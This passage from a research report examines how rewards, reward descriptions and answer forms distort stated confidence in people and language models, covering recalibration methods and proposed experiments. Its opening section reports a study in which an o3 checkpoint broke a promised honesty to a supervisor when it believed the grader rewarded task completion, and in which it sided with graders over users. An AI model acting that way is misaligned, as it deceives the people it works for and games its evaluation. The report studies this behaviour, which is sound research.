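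They applied this method to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
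|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain a difference of 78 points. When the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept the promise, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion.

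Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding tests about matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The method also passed a check on three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

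This is good evidence that a belief about the reward can change a model's behavior when its past training is the same. But Højmark and colleagues measured code style and broken promises, not stated confidence, and the promise test used only two checkpoints of one model. We still don't know whether a model that believes its grader rewards certainty would report 95% instead of 75%.

The study also gives a reason to be careful about describing a reward in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents partly because a capable model may recognize a grader preference stated in a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and followed the user's preference. Højmark and colleagues chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The same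 problem could affect any experiment that announces payoffs, because a model might become more cautious to satisfy the experimenter without weighing the payoffs at all.

### An experiment on descriptions and confidence

The available experiments don't show how the description of a reward, apart from the reward itself, affects a model's stated confidence. The experiments on rewards measure stated confidence but don't vary the description separately from the reward, and the experiment on beliefs about the grader measures other behavior.

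Researchers could fill this gap by combining the two methods. They could make three copies of a model trained with the combined reward and give each a different set of documents. The first set would say that the grader rewards accurate confidence, the second would say that it rewards sounding sure, and the third would contain similar documents on an unrelated subject. All three copies would then rate the same fixed answers, with a prompt that didn't mention scoring. Any difference in average confidence would come from the belief about the grader, because the training reward and the answers would be the same. Repeating this with earlier checkpoints would show whether further training makes stated confidence more sensitive to such beliefs.

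An experiment that varies only the prompt would need fewer resources. Each copy of the model would train with the same reward, but its prompt would include a true description of that reward, a false one or none. Testing all the copies without a description would show whether the wording used in training had a lasting effect.

### Choosing the reward and the wording

The combined reward is a sensible starting point for a developer who wants both accuracy and honest confidence. The weight on the Brier loss should be at most 1 unless the developer wants the model to give up when its chance of success is below a particular level. If the model is already accurate enough, training only its stated confidence is a good alternative and makes deliberately wrong answers much less likely.

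Either way, the reward depends on reliably judging whether the answer is right, so the judge should not see the stated confidence.

Developers should report accuracy separately for easy and hard questions during training. If accuracy falls mainly on the hard questions while calibration improves, the model may no longer be trying to answer them correctly. The training questions should also resemble those users will ask and include some the model can't answer, like the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

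The prompt should define the number, for example as "the probability that your answer is correct". The successful training runs described here did not include an explanation of the reward, so there is no strong reason to add one. Any explanation a developer does add should be true. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model would learn from a true description that its stated confidence doesn't count, so the developer should change the reward before describing it.

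A developer also can't fully control what a model believes about its grader. Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs with thousands of artificial articles and memos that all made the same point. Real documents about how a company grades its models could conceivably have a similar effect if they end up in the training data, though a few blog posts would probably have a much smaller one.

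## Testing whether instructions moved the report, and correcting for it

An analyst can test whether an instruction distorts reported probabilities by asking about events whose chances are known, giving the instruction to a random half of the participants, and comparing the two groups' reports. The same test works for a language model, with separate conversations in place of participants. Correcting the distortion is harder because the analyst has to estimate how far the instruction moved the reports, and that estimate may be wrong once the prompt, form or questions change.

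### A test with known probabilities

The events could be draws from an urn, with several chances on both sides of 50%, such as 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Everyone should get the same questions, answer form and payment, so that only the instruction differs. For each group, the analyst then fits a straight line:

report = intercept + slope × known chance

Suppose the average report is 0.32 when the known chance is 0.2, and 0.68 when it is 0.8. The slope is (0.68 − 0.32) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. In the mixture model from the section on answer forms, a report is (1 − α) × p + α × d, where d is the default and α is the weight on it. The slope is therefore 1 − α, so α is 0.4. The intercept is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, which equals α × d, so d is 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5.

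Other distortions produce different combinations of slope and average.

| Pattern | Report when the chance is 20% | Report when the chance is 80% | Slope | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| Compression toward 50% | 32% | 68% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Compression toward 25% | 22% | 58% | 0.6 | 40% |
| Five points off everything | 15% | 75% | 1 | 45% |
| Exaggeration | 10% | 90% | 1.33 | 50% |

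The average alone would miss compression toward 50%, and the slope alone would miss a uniform shift.

The test needs a group that doesn't see the instruction, because people make some errors whatever they read. In the *Online Appendices* to their urn study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) estimated a weight of 0.22 on 50% for students who saw the full payoff figures and 0.03 for those who saw none (p = 0.007 for the difference). With about 60 students per group and ten reports each, the difference had a standard error of about 0.07. An effect half as large would need roughly four times as many people to be equally clear.

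Counting misreports is a useful extra measure, but the count depends on how large an error must be to qualify. When Danz and colleagues ignored errors of five points or less, the misreport rates fell from 41.5% to 31.2% and from 21.7% to 16.2%.

The model should answer each question many times, each in a new conversation. Testing two or three paraphrases of each instruction would show whether the instruction changes the answers more than ordinary rewording does. If the prompt states the probability, the model only has to copy it, so the test should also include urn problems that require a calculation.

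A model's confidence in its own answers can't be checked against a known probability. Researchers can instead collect and grade a fixed set of answers, then compare the model's average confidence in the right and wrong ones, with and without the instruction. The instruction has shifted the reports if it lowers both averages equally, and has made them less informative if it narrows the gap between the averages.

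Researchers should also record how often the model gives no usable number. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, this happened in 1.8% to 10.7% of cases, depending on which of three equivalent confidence prompts was used. If the missing reports mostly concern hard questions, leaving them out will raise the average reported confidence. Calibration error is a poor measure for this test when a model uses only two or three numbers because, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) points out, most bins are then empty or nearly empty.

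### Opposite distortions that cancel out

Good calibration on average doesn't show that an instruction was harmless. Suppose an analyst collects 200 reports of 70%. Half come from people who believe 80% and hedge, and half from people who believe 60% and exaggerate. If their beliefs are accurate, 80 of the hedgers' events happen and 60 of the exaggerators' do. That makes 140 out of 200, or 70%, so the calibration error is zero even though everyone misreported by ten percentage points.

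The same thing could happen if a developer pooled a model's answers under a cautious system prompt and a bold one. The remedy is to calculate calibration separately for each instruction and, where possible, for each known chance.

Individual reports can also move in opposite directions under the same instruction. In Zihlmann's two-urn problems, 72% of the incorrect reports lay between the correct answer and the 50% default, and the other 28% had moved away from the default or past it. The average weight of 0.26 combines all these errors.

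### Whether the belief changed too

When the chance is shown on the screen, an instruction about scoring gives people no reason to believe a different number. On ordinary questions, the instruction might make them think harder and change their minds, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell whether it distorted their reports.

As with coaching, more right answers or better resolution would suggest that beliefs changed. But unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that beliefs stayed the same, because someone can go from 90% sure to 60% sure and still choose the same answer.

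Another check is to compare reports with choices. Suppose an instruction lowers the average report from 80% to 68%, but most people still prefer a bet on the event to a 75% chance of the same prize. Their beliefs probably haven't fallen as far as their reports. The equivalent for a model is to let it choose between answering and abstaining. Adding one line that invites abstention can affect a model's choices far more than changing the stakes does, so the wording around the choice has to stay the same.

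Token probabilities are harder to interpret because the same answer can have very different token probabilities in different prompts. Reading them in one neutral prompt solves this problem but removes the instruction, so the method can test whether training changed a model, but not whether a prompt did.

### People who care about the outcome

Bets are a poor guide to belief when the person has another stake in the event. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must believe he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if she values money twice as much when he recovers, because they can spend it together, the same indifference implies she believes the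 chance is 82%.

Scoring rules have this problem too, even the binarized rule. If the prize is worth v₁ to someone when the event happens and v₀ when it doesn't, their best report r satisfies

r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × (v₁ / v₀).

A voter who thinks a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and would value the prize twice as much if the candidate won, does best by reporting 67%.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that one extra choice can reveal the direction of such a misreport. The experimenter offers the voter a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second gives either the prize or the donation, but never both. The donation makes the candidate more likely to win, so a voter who values the prize more if the candidate wins prefers to get the two together. Choosing "both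 or neither" therefore means that the report was too high, and choosing "one or the other" means that it was too low.

The choice doesn't show how large the misreport was. The method also requires the voter to care about the donation only for its effect on the election. The proof assumes the voter picked the report that was best for them, so the method can't detect someone who entered 50% out of confusion.

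The 2023 paper infers a person's belief by asking about something in which the person has no further stake. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so her bets about that can reveal her beliefs. Suppose she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, she must believe that his chance of recovery is 60% on the drug and 40% on the placebo. The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference.

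### Recovering an average belief from two forms

When the distortion comes from the answer form, two randomly assigned forms are enough to estimate the average belief, provided the mixture model holds. Let the lower default be d₁ with average report r₁, and the higher default be d₂ with average report r₂:

r₁ = (1 − α)p + αd₁

r₂ = (1 − α)p + αd₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes p, the average belief, and leaves

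α = (r₂ − r₁) / (d₂ − d₁).

Either equation then gives

p = (r − αd) / (1 − α).

In Zihlmann's ranking experiment, people gave themselves a 38% chance of coming first of four on the yes-or-no form (default 50%) and 22% on the form with four ranks (default 25%). The weight on the default is therefore (0.38 − 0.22) / (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.64. The implied belief is (0.38 − 0.64 × 0.50) / 0.36 ≈ 17% on the yes-or-no form and (0.22 − 0.64 × 0.25) / 0.36 ≈ 17% on the four-rank form. The true average is 25%, so people who looked overconfident on the yes-or-no form look underconfident after the correction.

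The paper's own estimate is 15.5%, from unrounded averages of 37.7% and 21.6%. Rounding changes the estimate this much because dividing by 0.36 nearly triples any error in the averages.

The two forms have to imply the same belief because the formula sets the weight to make them agree, so their agreement is no evidence for the model. A third form would test the model. If the options were "first", "second", and "third or fourth", the default would be 33% and the model would predict an average report of about 27%.

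Zihlmann also supports the estimate with answers to another question. When everyone was asked for their single most likely rank, 15.8% chose first place, which is close to the corrected belief. But the share of people who choose first place is different from the probability they give to coming first. If everyone believed they had a 15.5% chance of coming first, nobody should have chosen it.

The evidence for underconfidence is also weaker than the corrected figure suggests. In this model, the belief is below 25% only if the average report on the four-rank form is below 25%. That average was 21.6%, and chance could explain its difference from 25% (p = 0.27). The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people were overconfident, but it doesn't establish that they were underconfident.

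### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that both groups hold the same average belief, that they put the same weight on the default, and that the default is an equal split for everyone. It fails if listing a draw reminds bettors that draws happen, or if people favor the middle of a numerical range. It also assumes that the weight doesn't depend on the belief, but in the Pittsburgh experiments the weight was about twice as large for chances of 20% and 80% as for 30% and 70%. Zihlmann notes, however, that people may rely on the default less near 0% and 100%.

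Some of these assumptions can be checked against the data. If they hold, changing the default should move the average report without changing how widely the reports vary, and the slope of the reports against a known chance should be the same on both forms. Zihlmann's data passed such checks, though the ranking experiment had only 101 people and could have missed a moderate difference.

The formula is also unsuitable for correcting one person's answer. With a weight of 0.64, a report of 80% on the yes-or-no form becomes (0.80 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 133%. In the urn experiment, where the weight was 0.26, about 80% of the corrected reports were at least as close to the right answer as the originals, but the average error didn't fall measurably until Zihlmann excluded reports that looked like simple mistakes.

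For the World Cup bets, the correction reduced the average absolute error in predicting results by 0.052 but left the squared error unchanged. Absolute error is equivalent to the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration, so squared error is the fairer test.

Zihlmann studied only people. A model that reports 90% or more for most of its answers may not have an equal split as its default, so an analyst should check the model's default before applying the formula.

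### Recovering beliefs from one distorted set

Danz and colleagues tried to recover beliefs without a second form. In their tournament study, men and women stated their chances of having come first, and only some participants saw the payoff figures. The researchers first took the reports of participants who hadn't seen the figures and replaced some of them with 25%, an even split, to see whether this would reproduce the distorted results of those who had. They then tried to correct the distorted results by treating the reports nearest 25% as distorted and replacing them with predictions based on gender and performance.

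| Reports used | Women's confidence minus men's, in points |
|---|---|
| Actual, without payoff figures | −14.8 |
| Forward: 22% of reports replaced | −11.5 |
| Forward: 50% replaced | −7.4 |
| Forward: replacement more likely for beliefs far from an even split | −7.6 |
| Actual, with payoff figures | −3.8 |
| Backward: 22% of reports replaced | −6.0 |
| Backward: 50% replaced | −4.4 |

The forward simulations accounted for much of the distortion, but the backward ones didn't come close to recovering the original gap. An analyst can't tell which reports of 25% are honest, or what the others would have been. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − α doesn't help much either, since a weight of 0.5 gives only −7.6. Part of the original gap may also be due to chance, which no correction would recover.

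Zihlmann's method has an advantage here because it estimates the weight from a randomized comparison. A researcher who suspects that a form or instruction distorts reports should therefore include the second version from the start.

### Recalibrating forecasts after the fact

If the outcomes of past forecasts are known, an analyst can correct new ones without knowing what caused the errors. The usual method is Platt scaling, which works with log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)):

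new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

If a is above 1, forecasts move outward, toward 0% or 100%. If it is below 1, they move inward. The b term raises or lowers all of them. Temperature scaling sets b to 0 and a to 1 divided by a number called the temperature.

Corrections that push probabilities away from 50% have worked well for some model forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines ten forecasts from a language model that can search the web. The model tended to hedge, for instance giving 60% to events that deserved 85%, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Platt scaling with a fixed at √3 ≈ 1.73 and b at zero lowered the mean squared error from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions. Fitting a and b to those same questions lowered it to 0.1071, but fitting them to an older set lowered it only to 0.1104, a smaller improvement than the fixed values gave.

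*AIA Forecaster* suggests that the hedging comes from training on human feedback, but it didn't test this. Expert human forecasters needed almost the same correction, with a best value of 1.72 for their median forecasts. Combining forecasts may be part of the reason. If several forecasters hold different evidence pointing the same way, someone with all of it would be surer than any of them, but their average is no surer than the surest forecaster. Moving the average away from 50% can therefore help even when nobody is hedging.

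By contrast, *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini's forecasts were too extreme, mainly when they favored "yes". The paper tested the model on two sets of yes-or-no questions, PolyGym (250 questions) and FutureX (231). The best corrections made the forecasts less extreme. The table shows what each correction does to the same forecast.

| Correction | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 80% |
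|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster (a = 1.73, b = 0) | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Fitted to PolyGym (a = 0.56, b = −0.51) | 22% | 38% | 57% |
| Fitted to FutureX (a = 0.38, b = −0.41) | 28% | 40% | 53% |

The system prompt told the model that questions about whether something will happen by a given date resolve "no" more often than the surrounding discussion suggests, and that it should move toward the base rate when the evidence was weak. The model was still overconfident about "yes".

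An outward correction can also fail for a new model from the same laboratory. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the fixed AIA correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1, and the mean squared error rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The correction also made forecasts for sets of mutually exclusive outcomes less consistent. For example, it would lower forecasts for three equally likely outcomes from 33% each to 23% each, so they would add up to only 69%.

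### Why a correction may not survive a new prompt

A correction reverses a particular distortion, so it adds error when that distortion is absent. Suppose reports under one prompt have a slope of 0.6 around 50%, as in the earlier example. Dividing each report's distance from 50% by 0.6 turns 68% back into 80%. If a new prompt removes the compression, the model will report 80% directly, and the same correction will raise that to 100%.

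Simple rewording may distort reports less. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* recalibrated eight grader models under three paraphrased prompts, and the average change in mean squared error differed between prompts by at most 0.03. Even so, 0.03 is several times the whole improvement in *AIA Forecaster*. The paraphrases all kept the same meaning, so this test doesn't cover prompts with a stated penalty or a request for caution.

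Corrections fitted to one set of questions don't always work on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that corrections carried over to new subjects for Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3 but gave no significant improvement for Llama 3.1. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, a correction fitted to PolyGym lowered the error on FutureX from 0.2212 to 0.2069, nearly as good as one fitted to FutureX itself (0.2033). A correction fitted to FutureX achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain on PolyGym. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) found no method that was best across all models, datasets and prompt styles.

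Developers should therefore fit a new correction whenever the prompt or model changes, and test it on questions they didn't use for fitting. If there are several forecasts of the same event, they should all be used for fitting or all for testing. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allowed forecasts of the same event in both groups in its historical tests, and warns that the results may be optimistic.

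Recalibration usually can't improve how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), all 22 fitted Platt corrections kept the answers in the same order of confidence. An extreme case in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) needed a temperature of about 48, which compressed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into about 50% to 62%. Software that withheld the least confident tenth of answers would still withhold the same ones, but software that withheld answers below 80% confidence would now withhold all of them.

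Recalibrating a reported probability also doesn't recover the belief behind it. If someone is sincerely 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time, recalibration changes their 95% to 80%. A decision-maker needs that corrected number, but a researcher studying overconfidence would have erased the gap they wanted to measure.

### A proposed experiment on rewards and descriptions

A proposed experiment would extend the previous section's prompt-only experiment by varying the training reward as well as its description. Researchers would train four versions of one model on the same questions, pairing each of two rewards with each of two descriptions.

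| Actual training reward | Prompt says only right answers count | Prompt says right answers and accurate confidence both count |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | True description | False description |
| Combined (right-or-wrong minus the Brier loss) | False description | True description |

All four versions would have to state a confidence during training, even where it earned no reward. Otherwise, the versions would differ in how much they had practiced stating confidence, as well as in how they were rewarded.

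Before training, the researchers would collect and grade about 2,000 answers from the original model. Each trained version would rate the same answers under three prompts, two with one description each and a third with neither. Comparing the ratings would show whether the wording used in training had a lasting effect. The main measures would be average stated confidence and the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers. The researchers would also ask urn questions with known probabilities and measure the slope of stated probability against actual probability.

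Suppose that changing the description raises average confidence by 10 points under the right-or-wrong reward but by only 2 under the combined reward. The 8-point difference would suggest that descriptions matter more when the reward doesn't depend on confidence. This is plausible, since the combined reward penalizes a model for following a misleading description.

Each combination would need several training runs, perhaps five, with different random starting points. Thousands of ratings from one run can't show whether another run would give the same result. Twenty runs are practical with a small open model, but a larger model might be more likely to notice that a description is false, so the result might not hold for it.
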